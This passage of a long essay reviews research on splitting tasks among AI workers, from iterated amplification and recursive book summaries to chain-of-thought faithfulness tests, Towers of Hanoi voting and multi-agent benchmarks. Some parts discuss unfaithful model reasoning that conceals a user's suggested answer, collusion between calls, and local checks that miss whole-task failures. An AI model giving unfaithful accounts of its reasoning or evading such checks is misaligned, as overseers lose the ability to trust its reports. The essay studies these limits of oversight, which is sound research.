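Shah had also predicted the difficulty before the relay began. He expected one hard problem to take the relay more than 50 times as long as one person, and thought a 45-minute problem much more feasible. He would have been more optimistic about 30-minute turns, which would leave each programmer more time to work after catching up.

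Ought described these experiments as exploratory and hoped at first to solve "simple" problems reliably. The puzzles and exam questions were fairly modest, but the time limits were severe. Each worker had ten minutes in the relay and 90 seconds in most Mosaic sessions. Shah recalled, without much confidence, that Ought had deliberately picked the hardest cases, which is only partly right for these experiments.

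### The task and the person dividing it

These arguments concern different things, and the planning cases help to separate them.

| Claim | Who made it | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| People divide problems badly | Wentworth | The person dividing the task |
| One subproblem that people can't divide ruins the scheme | Wentworth | The task, the divider and the size of each worker's turn |
| The best fix for one part may lie in another | The engineer | The task |
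| Copies would have no conflicting interests | Wei Dai | The workers |
| Every copy can use the same protocol | Shah | The cost of finding a good division |

A failed attempt to divide a problem is only weak evidence that the problem can't be divided. Someone who had tried dividing a Rubik's Cube only by its pieces, and not by Thistlethwaite's stages, might have concluded that it couldn't be done. Failure doesn't mean that the person was careless either, since in the worst case finding a workable order is as hard as solving the whole problem by brute force.

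This doesn't rescue the schemes Wentworth was criticizing. His phrase was "non-human-factorable", and a good division is no help if the people dividing the problem, or AI systems that imitate them, can't find it. Shah's point about protocols is a better answer. Korf's program had to build its table of macros only once to solve every cube, and a developer could likewise spend years on a method of division that millions of copies of an AI system then use. But research questions may have much less in common than cubes, which all obey the same rules.

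The argument from a single exception also depends on how much one worker can do, because a job that nobody can divide is a problem only if one worker can't finish it in one turn. A 45-minute job of this kind would stop a relay with ten-minute turns but not one with day-long turns. With day-long turns, however, an overseer must check a whole day's work at once, which dividing the task was supposed to avoid.

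*The Plan − 2023 Version* emphasizes the task, arguing that "it's the problem space which determines the good factorizations". In its example, a team that tests widgets proposes a giant resonator that will shake the whole office building. The manager sees that this doesn't affect the budget for office space and approves it without consulting the other teams. The proposal respects every boundary the manager drew because none of them covers vibration. The person dividing the work still has some choice, because a division can work under one description of a problem and fail under another, as with the Eight Puzzle.

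Wei Dai's point is about the workers, not the task or whoever divides it. The workers who booked Ana's trip also had no conflicting interests, but their dates still clashed. Unlimited free labour would help prevent such clashes, because extra workers could compare every booking with every other. It would help much less with the resonator, unless a worker thought to ask whether it shook the building.

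## Summarising books and answering questions by parts

People did all the work in the relay and in Mosaic, and it went slowly. Iterated amplification gives most of the work to a model, which learns from the answers that a person and several copies of the model produce together. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed it for tasks too hard for one person to do or judge, such as comparing two designs for a city's transit system.

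### Iterated amplification

Call the person H and the model X. Training consists of four processes that run at the same time:

1. H takes a question and asks X a subquestion that would help. After several subquestions, H uses X's answers to answer the original question.
2. A second model learns from records of these sessions to imitate H, so that the person has less to do.
3. The imitator and X answer many more questions in the same way.
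4. X learns to give these combined answers directly, without asking any subquestions.

At first X answers at random, so H can answer only questions that need no help. Once X learns to answer those, H can break slightly harder questions into pieces X can handle, and X learns to answer the harder ones too. If this keeps working, X ends up imitating a huge team of copies of H, like the tree of fifteen-minute workers in Ought's thought experiment.

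Christiano and colleagues point out that X may learn to treat a problem as a whole and solve it in a totally different way from the team. An overseer who approved every step of the team's reasoning would know how the team produced X's training answers, but not how X reaches its own.

### Five tasks that divide exactly

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five algorithmic tasks, with a short program in place of H. One task gives a rule σ for shuffling 64 items and asks where item x ends up after many shuffles. The program uses the fact that

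σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x)).

One task, finding where an item lands after 20 shuffles, was split into two questions: where the item lands after 10, and then where an item starting from that place lands after 10 more. The other tasks were to evaluate a chain of definitions, add up a function's values over all inputs that match a pattern, find the label of a group of connected points, and find the distance between two points in a network.

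In all five, the subquestions are about a fixed set of facts. The right answer to a subquestion doesn't depend on why someone asked it, and one answer can't make another wrong. The second question about the shuffle has to wait for the first, but the program only needs to copy the first answer into it. The researchers left out the part of X's network that would have let questions influence each other, because the questions should be independent.

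X learned all five tasks almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers. It used the program only 6,000 to 24,000 times per task, while ordinary training took tens of millions of examples. But the researchers acknowledge that these results don't show whether people can divide interesting real tasks.

Dividing a task exactly into parts doesn't prevent ordinary mistakes either. In early experiments by the research group EleutherAI, GPT-3 worked through nested arithmetic step by step. It got 66% of the simplest expressions right, but only 17% of those with three levels of nesting. Without the steps, it got 15% and 2% right.

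Christiano and colleagues expect amplification to work on real tasks because several copies of X only have to do slightly better together than one copy alone. For the transit system, they suggest subquestions such as how many people will use each design and how often there will be delays. These answers interact, since delays put passengers off. H can deal with this by asking about delays first and including the answer in the question about passengers, but only if H suspects the two are connected.

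### A tree of summaries

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI tried a related method on a more realistic task. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, they trained GPT-3 models to summarise whole books, mostly novels. These models could read only 2,048 tokens at once (about 1,500 words), so a program cut each book into passages. The model summarised the passages, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book.

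| Level | What the model summarised | Maximum length of summary |
|---|---|---|
| Passages | About 600 tokens of the book | 128 tokens |
| First merge | 10 to 13 passage summaries | 192 tokens |
| Later merges | Up to about eight summaries | 384 tokens |

An average book had about 200 passages and usually needed three rounds of merging. The model's input also included as many earlier summaries from the same level as would fit, so that it could interpret references to earlier events.

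The labellers either wrote summaries or chose the better of two. They judged each summary only against the text that the model had been given, which after the first level was a set of other summaries. This saved a lot of time, because reading a whole book took a labeller over 12 hours and summarising it took another hour, more than 50 times as long as a single task in the tree. But the training rewards also covered only one task at a time, so the model was not penalised for leaving out something that a later merge would need.

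In the final evaluation, a global check, two labellers read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated summaries of it from 1 to 7. The best model's summaries scored 6 just over 5% of the time and 5 just over 15% of the time, but on average they were much worse than summaries written by people. Ratings for whole books were also significantly lower than ratings for any of the individual tasks. Wu and colleagues attribute this to errors that build up at each level. Errors can build up without any interaction between passages, so the gap doesn't show how much harm interactions did.

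Many of the summaries read like lists of events. The labellers complained most often that the model confused characters and got their relationships wrong. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned that he had been president.

Some errors clearly came from dividing books into parts. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand, and the model wrote that he had asked for "her hand in marriage". The rest of the chapter shows that he wanted a dance. A labeller who saw only that passage could easily have made the same mistake.

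### A dry coat in chapter 2

Wu and colleagues also worried about details that become important only later, as in mystery novels. Suppose that in chapter 2 of a mystery, two brothers quarrel over a will in a hotel. Dr Hale comes in, says she has just walked from the nine o'clock train, and hangs up a dry coat. The next morning one of the brothers is dead. In chapter 20, the inspector remarks that it rained throughout the evening of the quarrel, and Hale confesses.

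| Text | Summary | Result of the local check |
|---|---|---|
| Chapter 2 | Two brothers quarrel over a will. Dr Hale arrives and says she came on the late train. | Pass |
| Chapter 20 | The inspector mentions the rain, and Hale confesses to the murder. | Pass |
| Both summaries | After a quarrel over a will, a man is murdered. Dr Hale confesses when the inspector mentions the rain. | Pass |

OpenAI told its labellers to penalise unimportant details, so a labeller who had read only chapter 2 should prefer a summary that omits the coat. The summary of chapter 20 is accurate, and the final summary combines the two chapter summaries well. But someone who had read the book would fail the final summary because it leaves out the coat, which is the clue that solves the murder. The model that merges the summaries can't restore this clue because the coat isn't in the text it was given.

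Chapter 20 changes how much the sentence about the coat matters, but it doesn't undo anything in chapter 2, so this isn't clobbering. If the cook had turned out to be the murderer, leaving out the coat would have been right. A local check can't distinguish these two cases, just as it couldn't with the two customers who wanted different things from the same blocks.

Showing the model earlier summaries doesn't help, because the coat is already missing from them. The model also can't keep every detail in case it matters. If each of the four rounds of summarising keeps one small detail in five, only one in 625 reaches the final summary.

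Some details are important only in combination. Wu and colleagues give the example of small hints of growing love or resentment, each too minor for a chapter summary. *Reading Between the Chapters* (2026) tests AI systems on 1,853 questions that connect distant parts of 14 books. One question is about a cough that recurs in chapters 16, 24 and 40 and shows a character's decline. A summariser working on chapter 16 alone has little reason to mention it.

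### Looking for the missing detail

In a small experiment, Wu and colleagues attached a question to every task in the tree and asked the model for the answer or any relevant information. They judged that the final output answered 29 of 100 questions correctly, compared with 10 for ordinary summaries. In the hotel mystery, the question "How did the inspector know that Hale was lying?" would give the model a reason to look closely at her arrival. But someone has to think of the question, and the model has to go through the whole book again for each new one.

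An overseer could check the first summary for events it leaves unexplained. A careful reader would ask why a remark about rain makes someone confess. This check wouldn't reveal that the cough is missing from a summary, because leaving it out creates no obvious gap.

Another option is to compare the passages in pairs. *Which Long Documents Matter?* (2026) gives a language model two distant fragments of a document and asks whether someone who had read only the later one would misunderstand it for lack of something specific in the earlier one. Applying this test to every pair of 200 passages would take 19,900 comparisons, which is feasible for a model. The test might connect the rain to the coat, but it could miss a pattern that appears only across three or more passages.

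Many models no longer need the tree because they can read a whole book at once. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026) used GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5, which can each read about a million tokens, enough for a very long novel. A model that reads the whole mystery can connect the coat with the rain. But a person checking its summary still has to read the book or rely on smaller checks, and *LongNovel* (2026) argues that finding errors in summaries of novels requires comparing chapters. Interactions between parts of a book are therefore now more of a problem for the checker than for the summariser.

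### Answering subquestions in isolation

So far, hiding context from a worker has only caused harm. It can also help if the context is misleading.

Language models often write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. An overseer can read this reasoning, but it may not be faithful, meaning it may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues compared three ways of producing reasoning in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023).

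One of their example questions is whether the cartoon dog Scooby-Doo could fit in a kangaroo's pouch. With ordinary chain of thought, the model reasons freely and then answers. With decomposition in one context, it writes and answers subquestions, such as how big a Great Dane is, while the original question is still visible. With isolated subquestions, it answers each one in a fresh context without the original question or the other subquestions. It can copy an earlier answer into a later subquestion, and at the end it gets the original question and all the subquestions and answers.

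The researchers tested an Anthropic model from the Claude 1.3 generation on 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four datasets. To measure faithfulness, they planted a mistake in the model's reasoning and checked whether the final answer changed. If it didn't, the model was probably ignoring its written reasoning. They also had the user suggest a wrong answer. The model never mentioned this suggestion in its reasoning, so any loss of accuracy is a sign of unfaithfulness.

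| Method | Accuracy | Answers changed by a planted mistake | Accuracy lost after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 86.0% | 9.6% | 21.3 points |
| Decomposition in one context | 85.6% | 28.7% | 29.1 points |
| Isolated subquestions | 81.8% | 33.6% | 9.2 points |

Isolation gave the most faithful reasoning and the lowest accuracy of the three, though it beat the 79.7% the model scored when it saw worked examples but wrote no reasoning. Cutting the reasoning short also affected the answers most when the subquestions were isolated. The methods did not clearly differ on another test of bias, in which the correct answer to every worked example was "A".

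Answering each subquestion separately causes both the gain and the loss. A model asked only how big a Great Dane is can't adjust its answer to please a user who thinks Scooby-Doo would fit, but it also can't use the original question to work out what an unclear subquestion means. Radhakrishnan and colleagues found that the model sometimes wrote subquestions that made no sense alone, then asked them again without fixing them. Some bias remains because the last step shows the model the user's suggestion again.

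Isolating subquestions can improve accuracy. After a wrong suggestion from the user, accuracy is about 65% for chain of thought, 57% for decomposition in one context and 73% for isolated subquestions, calculated by subtracting the losses in the table from the ordinary scores. Whether to isolate a worker therefore depends on whether the hidden context is more likely to help or mislead it. The model summarising *Pride and Prejudice* needed the rest of the chapter, but the user's suggestion made the model answering questions less accurate.

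These figures come from one model, now several generations old, and the researchers were unsure whether the trade-off would persist after training on decomposition. But *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) still found unfaithful reasoning in newer models, in 15 to 25% of cases for the strongest it tested. *RFEval* (2026) found no reliable relationship between accuracy and faithfulness after accounting for differences between models and tasks, so it seems possible for a method to improve both.

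### Three ways to lose information

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, separate three reasons why a system that reads a long text in chunks may do badly. Cross-chunk dependence means that the answer depends on connections between chunks. Model noise is the confusion that grows as a model reads a longer input. Aggregator noise comes from combining the notes on each chunk badly. The share of the ideal score that the system keeps is

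ρ = ρ_task × ρ_agg × ρ_model.

The first factor is the share of the ideal score that remains if the notes on each chunk are as good as their format allows and the system combines them as well as possible. The second is the share of this that remains when the system uses its actual method of combining notes. The third is the share of that result that remains when the workers' actual notes replace the best possible ones. If each factor is 0.9, the system gets about 73% of the ideal score.

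It is unclear how this applies to the dry coat. If the ideal notes are those that someone who had read the whole book would write, they mention the coat. Leaving it out would then count as model noise, even though the worker who read chapter 2 couldn't have known it mattered.

The experiments are easier to interpret. Several models worked on texts of 128,000 tokens, in chunks of different sizes. These are some of the scores for Llama 3.1 70B, where 1 is perfect:

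| Task | Whole text | 1,000-token chunks | 16,000-token chunks | 64,000-token chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a value in a list | 0.15 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Find a number by its rank | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| Summarise | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Name a hidden speaker in a script | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.17 |

Dividing the text helped a lot with the lists, because the model did poorly on long inputs. It lowered the score when the model had to identify a speaker from conversations throughout a script. Letting neighbouring chunks overlap by 1,000 tokens didn't improve that score, presumably because the useful clues were further apart. The speaker results are weak evidence, though, since the model correctly identified fewer than one speaker in five even with the whole script.

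The summarising scores measure how many words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary, so leaving out the coat would barely lower them. A better score from smaller chunks therefore doesn't show that the summaries kept the connections between chapters.

Sometimes changing what the workers report removes the dependence. Suppose the task is to find the second-smallest number in a list, and one worker has 1, 8 and 9 while another has 2, 6 and 7. If each reports the second-smallest number in their part, they correctly report 8 and 6, but the answer for the whole list is 2. In the researchers' system, a planning model instead asked each worker for the two smallest numbers. In this example, the workers would report 1, 8, 2 and 6, which is enough to find the answer. This always works, because any number among the two smallest overall is also among the two smallest in its part. Nobody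 knows a similarly short list of what to report from each chapter of a mystery that would be enough to solve it.

Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, build on this work in a model of agents that pass work along a chain.

### Letting the model write the division

OpenAI's program cut every book the same way, whatever the reader wanted to know. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, instead let a model decide how to divide its input. Their system stores the text outside the model, and the model writes code to search it, cut it up and send pieces to other copies of itself or to a smaller model.

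One of their tests is to find all the pairs of entries in a dataset that meet some condition. This requires considering almost every possible pair, so the answer depends heavily on connections between chunks. The texts were only 32,000 tokens long, well within GPT-5's limit.

| Method | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 reads everything | 0.1 |
| An agent repeatedly condenses the text into summaries | 0.1 |
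| GPT-5 writes code but can't delegate | 43.9 |
| GPT-5 writes code and delegates, up to three levels deep | 76.0 |

Condensing the text fails because any entry might belong to a pair. Code can examine each entry separately, store the results and then loop over all the pairs. The chunks still depend on each other, but the program handles that dependence explicitly. More delegation doesn't always help. On questions about large collections of code, the score was 58 with no delegation, 66 with two levels and 58 with three.

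The pairs task also specifies which connections the model's loop should look for. A program for summarising the mystery could compare every pair of chapters and still not check whether anyone's coat was dry. An overseer would have to check what the program looked for, as well as the answers it got from each part.

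## A million steps of the Towers of Hanoi

A model that divides a task itself may look for the wrong connections between the parts. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, avoided this by choosing the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle that people already knew how to divide. They split it into more than a million moves and gave each one to a fresh call to a language model.

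The Towers of Hanoi puzzle starts with a stack of disks on the first of three pegs, with the largest disk at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575 moves, the same number as the row of 20 switches.

A short program can solve the puzzle, but the researchers wanted to know how long language models could follow instructions without a mistake. In earlier tests they cite, reasoning models from 2025 had to write out the whole solution themselves. The models usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, but with more disks their success rate soon fell to zero.

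### One move per call

Each call to GPT-4.1 mini received the rules, the previous move, the positions of all the disks and this procedure:

- If the previous move did not move the smallest disk, move the smallest disk one peg clockwise (from the first peg to the second, the second to the third, or the third to the first).
- If the previous move did move the smallest disk, make the only legal move that leaves it where it is.

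The model had to return the next move and the resulting positions, which the system then copied into the next call. No call required information about how the disks had reached their positions or how much of the puzzle was left.

The system called the model at least three times for every move, and kept calling it until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. It discarded any answer that was in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens, because these usually meant the model had become confused. About one in ten answers longer than roughly 700 tokens was wrong, compared with around one in a thousand shorter ones.

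Suppose each call is right with probability p, all the wrong calls give the same wrong answer, and mistakes are independent. If an answer needs a lead of k votes, the right one wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

If p is 0.999, this gives:

| Lead needed | Chance of a wrong move | Chance that all 1,048,575 moves are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | 1 in 1,000 | Practically zero |
| 2 votes | About 1 in a million | 35% |
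| 3 votes | About 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

Each vote added to the required lead makes a wrong move about 1,000 times less likely, so a task 1,000 times as long needs a lead only about one vote larger. In general, the lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps s, and the total number of votes grows in proportion to s ln s.

Assigning more moves to each call would quickly raise the total cost of the calls. Answers count as votes for the same option only if they match exactly, and if p is the probability of getting one move right, a call that makes m moves gets them all right with probability pᵐ. With p = 0.999 and a required lead of three votes, assigning 1,000 moves to each call would multiply the total cost by about 2.7, and assigning 10,000 would multiply it by about 22,000.

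Mistakes were not completely independent. Move 10,241 took 18 votes, far more than any other. In two of the wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues print, the model read the list for one peg from the wrong end and mistook the bottom disk for the top one. It then moved the same wrong disk in both answers but recorded the disk's new position differently, so the two votes didn't count together. This split helped the right answer, which eventually won, but voting can't fix a mistake that most calls make in the same way.

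### Why correct moves add up

The vote on each move is a local check, and it was enough here because the procedure determines the correct move from the previous move and the current positions. If a call receives the right positions and follows the procedure, it will pass on the right positions. So if the first call starts from the right positions and every call follows the procedure, the final positions must be right.

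Each move affects later ones by changing which moves are legal. But the only facts about the past that matter are the positions of the disks and which disk moved last. The positions take only 20 numbers in three lists to describe. The system passes them on in full, so no one has to decide what to leave out of a summary.

The procedure itself also has to be right. It works for 20 disks because 20 is even. With 19 disks, the same instructions would move the whole stack to the second peg instead of the third. Every call could follow the procedure perfectly and every vote could be unanimous, but the puzzle would still end in the wrong position. No local check would detect the error, because every move would be the one the instructions required.

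Meyerson and colleagues suggest that very small steps could make AI systems safer. Each call is given little information and can do little, so it is easier to audit, and collusion between separate calls would be harder. The puzzle only partly supports this. An auditor could check any move without understanding the puzzle, but would need to understand it to know whether the procedure was suitable for 19 disks.

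### Without a procedure

The researchers supplied the procedure so that they could test following a plan separately from finding one. *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), by the Cognizant laboratory that led the work, describes the result as "flawless execution of a known plan" and lists planning as a next step. The models could probably have supplied this plan themselves, since it was the one they suggested most often when given none. But the Towers of Hanoi is a famous puzzle, and a new research problem has no well-known procedure.

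Without a procedure, someone has to decide what counts as a correct step. *Curriculum Guided Massive Multi Agent System Solving For Robust Long Horizon Tasks* (2025) accepts any legal sequence of moves, however long. It counts a move as an error only if the move takes a disk from under another, puts a larger disk on a smaller one, or returns a disk to the peg it came from. A checker that looked only for these errors would approve a system that moved the smallest disk around the three pegs forever.

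Someone who understands the puzzle can write a better check. The best move from any position can be found by giving each disk a target peg, from the largest disk to the smallest. The largest disk's target is the third peg. If a disk is already on its target, the next smaller disk has the same target. Otherwise, the next smaller disk has to get out of the way, so its target is the peg that is neither the larger disk's current peg nor its target. The best move is to put the smallest disk that isn't on its target onto its target. Finding it takes at most 20 short steps, so it is easy to check whether a move brings the puzzle closer to being solved, unlike with Rubik's Cube.

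Legality is an even weaker check when moves are irreversible. *LEAD* (2026) tests one step per call on the Towers of Hanoi and on Checkers Jumping, in which two blocks of n coloured pieces have to swap places along a row with one gap. A piece can slide into the gap or jump over one other piece into it, and the shortest solution takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. In the usual version, pieces can't move backwards. Suppose there are two red pieces on the left and two blue pieces on the right, with the gap between them. If the inner red piece slides right and the other red piece slides after it, both moves are legal, but no piece can move again and the puzzle can't be solved.

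Meyerson and colleagues also ran a small test in which the system chose how to split the task. Some calls proposed ways to split a multiplication into two simpler problems, and others voted on the proposals. With enough votes, GPT-4.1 mini got every product of two five-digit numbers right, and 95% of those with six digits. This shows that models can sometimes find a way to split a task, but multiplication splits exactly into parts that don't affect each other. For example, to multiply 12,345 by 67,890, one worker can multiply 12,345 by 67,000, another can multiply it by 890, and a third can add the results.

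Voting on how to divide the work has the same weakness as voting on moves. Most calls might split a conversation about gardening into questions about gardening, as GPT-5-mini did, and include no question about whether the AI was behaving suspiciously.

### When several agents beat one

Other experiments divide tasks that have no ready-made procedure. The largest of these, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), compared single agents with teams in 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. Both had the same tools and the same total budget, so each member of a team had a smaller budget than an agent working alone.

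The results depended heavily on the task. PlanCraft asks agents to craft objects in the game Minecraft, and Finance Agent gives them the work of a junior financial analyst. These are the average scores, where 1 is perfect:

| Arrangement | PlanCraft | Finance Agent |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 0.568 | 0.349 |
| Several agents that never communicate | 0.170 | About 0.55 |
| A coordinator directs the others | 0.282 | 0.631 |
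| All the agents discuss the task | 0.332 | 0.609 |
| A coordinator and some discussion | 0.346 | 0.604 |

Teams scored 39 to 70% lower than a single agent on PlanCraft and 57 to 81% higher on Finance Agent. Across all six sets of tasks, the average effect of using a team was close to zero.

Kim and colleagues say the losses occur because crafting steps must be done in order, whereas agents can research a company's filings, news and operations separately. But the Towers of Hanoi is also completely sequential, and dividing it worked for over a million steps in a row, so a fixed order can't be the whole explanation.

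Their example from PlanCraft suggests a simpler cause. One agent makes a stone wall in three turns: it looks up the recipe, puts the stone in the crafting grid and crafts the wall. A team with a coordinator assigns one agent to look up the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall. The first two jobs are unnecessary, because looking up a recipe is instant and every agent can see the inventory. No agent undoes another's work, but the team spends much of its limited budget on messages. In the Towers of Hanoi, there was no discussion between calls, and the researchers paid for more than three million of them.

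PlanCraft was also easier than Finance Agent for a single agent. Kim and colleagues found that teams tended not to help once one agent could solve more than about 45% of the problems. This might explain part of the difference, but its effect is hard to separate from that of order with only six sets of tasks. Their statistical model correctly predicted the best arrangement in 87% of the cases held back for testing, but explained only about 37% of the variation in scores.

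### A good division and six automatic ones

In *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether software could find a good way to divide a task, using a task they built to have one. Each of its 588 problems contains tables of share prices and the trades of two to six investors. Every investor has one unfinished trade, and the question is which investor could first, or last, have completed theirs at a price that met a profit target.

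The investors don't affect each other, so one worker can find the possible dates for each. For each investor, the steps must be done in order: find the past trades, work out the profit so far, calculate the price needed and look for days with that price. The researchers' own system uses one model call to identify the investors and the target, others to find prices, and others to do the calculations. Ordinary code passes the results along and makes the final comparison.

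They compared this with taking a majority vote of five answers from one model, and with six frameworks that design a team automatically. Some of the results for GPT-5 were:

| Method | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of five answers | 57.0% | $478 |
| Division designed by the researchers | 96.5% | $555 |
| MAS-Orchestra | 63.0% | $910 |
| DyLAN | 61.3% | $1,190 |
| AFlow | 56.9% | $901 |
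| MAS-Zero | 33.8% | $9,239 |

The automatic frameworks failed mainly because they didn't really divide the work. On another test, DyLAN's GPT-5 agents agreed immediately more than 90% of the time, so the system was in effect a vote that used a lot of compute. Half of AFlow's 14 final designs just ran one prompt three times and combined the answers. These results don't show that division is harmful, but they do show how hard it is for software to find a good division, even when the task has an obvious one.

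The gain from the researchers' division is harder to interpret. The division split the problem by investor, gave each call a shorter text and moved some of the work to ordinary code, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these changes. The gain also depends on how capable the workers are. The same division raised GPT-OSS-120B's score only from 26.1% to 36.1%. GPT-4o's score rose only from 22.1% to 22.6%, because it kept making mistakes when it looked up prices and did calculations.

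### Long contexts and handoffs

Anchan and Sen try to explain these conflicting results with a model based on two sources of error, the attention tax and the handoff tax. The attention tax arises when an agent works alone, because it has to work from a growing record of what it has done and may make more mistakes as the record gets longer. The handoff tax arises when a new agent takes over with a short summary instead of the full record, because the summary may leave out something the new agent needs.

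If a step fails with probability ε, Anchan and Sen give it a loss of g = −ln(1 − ε), which is close to ε when failures are rare. The losses for all the steps and handoffs add up to a total G, and the task succeeds with probability e⁻ᴳ.

Their example is an agent that goes through a ledger one transaction at a time. The instructions take up 1,000 tokens, each transaction adds 400, and a summary takes 300. The numbers are illustrative. With c tokens in its context, an agent's loss on one step is

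g(c) = 0.002 + 0.000005c,

and each handoff costs another 0.02.

An agent working alone has 1,000 + 400t tokens in its context at step t, so its loss is 0.007 + 0.002t. It fails about 1% of the time on the first transaction, 5% on the 22nd and 19% on the 100th. If a new agent takes over at every step, each agent after the first has only 1,700 tokens to read. Its loss is 0.0105, or 0.0305 including the handoff. For a ledger with L transactions, the totals are

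G = 0.008L + 0.001L² for one agent, and

G = 0.009 + 0.0305(L − 1) for a new agent at every step.

From the 12th transaction onwards, the new agent is more reliable than the old one would have been. The earlier handoffs reduced reliability, though, and the chain of single-step agents only makes up for that loss at the 22nd transaction. With 21 transactions, the totals (lower is better) are 0.609 for one agent and 0.619 for the chain. With 22, they are 0.660 and 0.650.

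On a long ledger, the best number of steps per agent is about √(2 × 0.02 / 0.002), or 4.5, so using a new agent at every step isn't the best division either. Giving each agent five steps reduces the number of handoffs and still leaves each agent little to read.

| Transactions | One agent succeeds | New agent at every step | New agent every five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84% | 75% | 85% |
| 20 | 57% | 56% | 71% |
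| 50 | 6% | 22% | 41% |
| 100 | 0.002% | 5% | 16% |

If a longer context didn't cause more mistakes, handoffs would only do harm, and one agent should do the whole ledger. As models get better at using long contexts, the point at which dividing the work helps should therefore come later.

The model also shows why the Towers of Hanoi needed complete handoffs. With a handoff tax of 0.02, a chain of a million agents would almost certainly fail, even if no agent made a mistake of its own. The chain has a good chance of succeeding only if the handoff tax and the chance of a wrong vote are both around one in a million or less.

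How steeply mistakes increase depends on what counts as a mistake. Anchan and Sen gave the model gpt-oss-20b arithmetic problems after up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant text. With the longest text, it got about as many answers wrong as with none, but 25.5% of its responses left out the final line that the instructions required. It never left out that line when there was no extra text. Most of the responses without the line still contained the right number, so a person would have accepted them, but a program looking for the final line would not.

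### Predicting the result on real ledgers

Anchan and Sen then tested their model on ledgers with real dependencies. Besides deposits, withdrawals and fees, the ledgers contained holds (which set money aside), releases (which return it) and reversals (which cancel an earlier transaction). A release or reversal came 3 to 12 steps after the transaction it referred to and gave only that transaction's reference number, so the agent had to already know the amount.

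One version of the system used a single agent. The other used a new agent every five transactions and gave it a note containing the balance, the open holds and the last twelve transactions. Both used gpt-oss-20b. The single agent got 2.7% of steps wrong when its context was below 2,000 tokens, and 71% when it was above 36,000. Anchan and Sen used this relationship between context length and error rate, along with a separate measurement of the handoff tax, to calculate that the chain of agents should start to outperform the single agent at 10 transactions. They then compared the predicted success rates with the measured rates on 100 ledgers of each length.

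| Transactions | One agent, predicted | One agent, observed | Five-step agents, predicted | Five-step agents, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46% | 50% | 61% | 69% |
| 50 | 1% | 6% | 27% | 24% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 7% | 11% |

The chain won at all three lengths, and every prediction was within 9 percentage points. The agreement for the single agent is less impressive than it looks, because the curve came from those same runs. The five-step agents are a better test, although Anchan and Sen settled the details of the analysis only after finishing all the runs. They also didn't try any ledgers shorter than 20 transactions, so they haven't shown that the single agent wins below 10, an estimate whose uncertainty runs from 6 to 27.

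The success rates in the table leave out fees, which show how one mistake can spread. A fee is a percentage of the balance, so an agent that receives the wrong balance will calculate the wrong fee even if its arithmetic is correct. In the chain, the share of wrong fees rose from 7% in the first ten transactions to 72% after the fiftieth. When the balance before a late fee was right, only 3 of 55 fees were wrong. A local check that took the incoming balance as given would pass most of the other wrong fees.

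The notes worked partly because the researchers knew what to put in them. Each note listed the last 12 transactions, and no release or reversal referred to anything more than 12 steps back. If a reversal could cancel a deposit from 40 steps earlier, the deposit's amount would be missing from the note.

### Interaction as a handoff cost

The formula for G assumes that steps fail independently and that the task succeeds exactly when every step does. The model can therefore account for interaction only through the handoff tax, when a summary leaves out information that another agent needed. These assumptions are reasonable for the ledger, where the correct balance is the sum of the correct changes. They also fit the Towers of Hanoi, as long as the procedure is correct.

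The formula doesn't fit the room with the dirty floor. If none of the three workers makes a mistake and each passes on a perfect description of the room, every loss is zero and the formula gives them a 100% chance of success. But the floor will be dirty every time because the sweeper goes first.

This could be called a handoff problem, because nobody told the sweeper to wait for the painter. But Anchan and Sen could measure the handoff tax only because the program that generated the ledgers supplied the right answer for every step. To measure it for the three workers, someone would first have to know that a clean floor at the end of the sweeper's turn was the wrong answer, which an overseer who relies on local checks doesn't know.

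## Coding agents: every part passes and the whole fails

Most real work has no answer key, unlike Anchan and Sen's ledgers. When an AI agent writes software, automatic tests can show whether certain functions return the right values. But the project's maintainers, who decide which changes go into the code, also care whether a change is documented, easy to read and safe for the rest of the program.

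### Tests and full review

METR's *Research Update*, from August 2025, compares these two standards. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, gave 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The projects' developers had needed between 20 minutes and four hours for each task, and 1.3 hours on average. METR then ran tests that the agent had not seen, which the developers had written for their own solutions.

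The agent passed all the tests for a task 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points. METR also reviewed 15 of its changes by hand. Four of these had passed the tests, but METR judged that none of the 15 was ready to merge, meaning to add to the project's main code. The reviewers looked for five kinds of failure:

| Failure | 11 changes that failed the tests | 4 changes that passed |
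|---|---|---|
| The core function is missing or wrong | 100% | 1 of 4 |
| Major parts of the new code have no adequate tests | 91% | 4 of 4 |
| Documentation is missing or below the project's standard | 89% | 3 of 4 |
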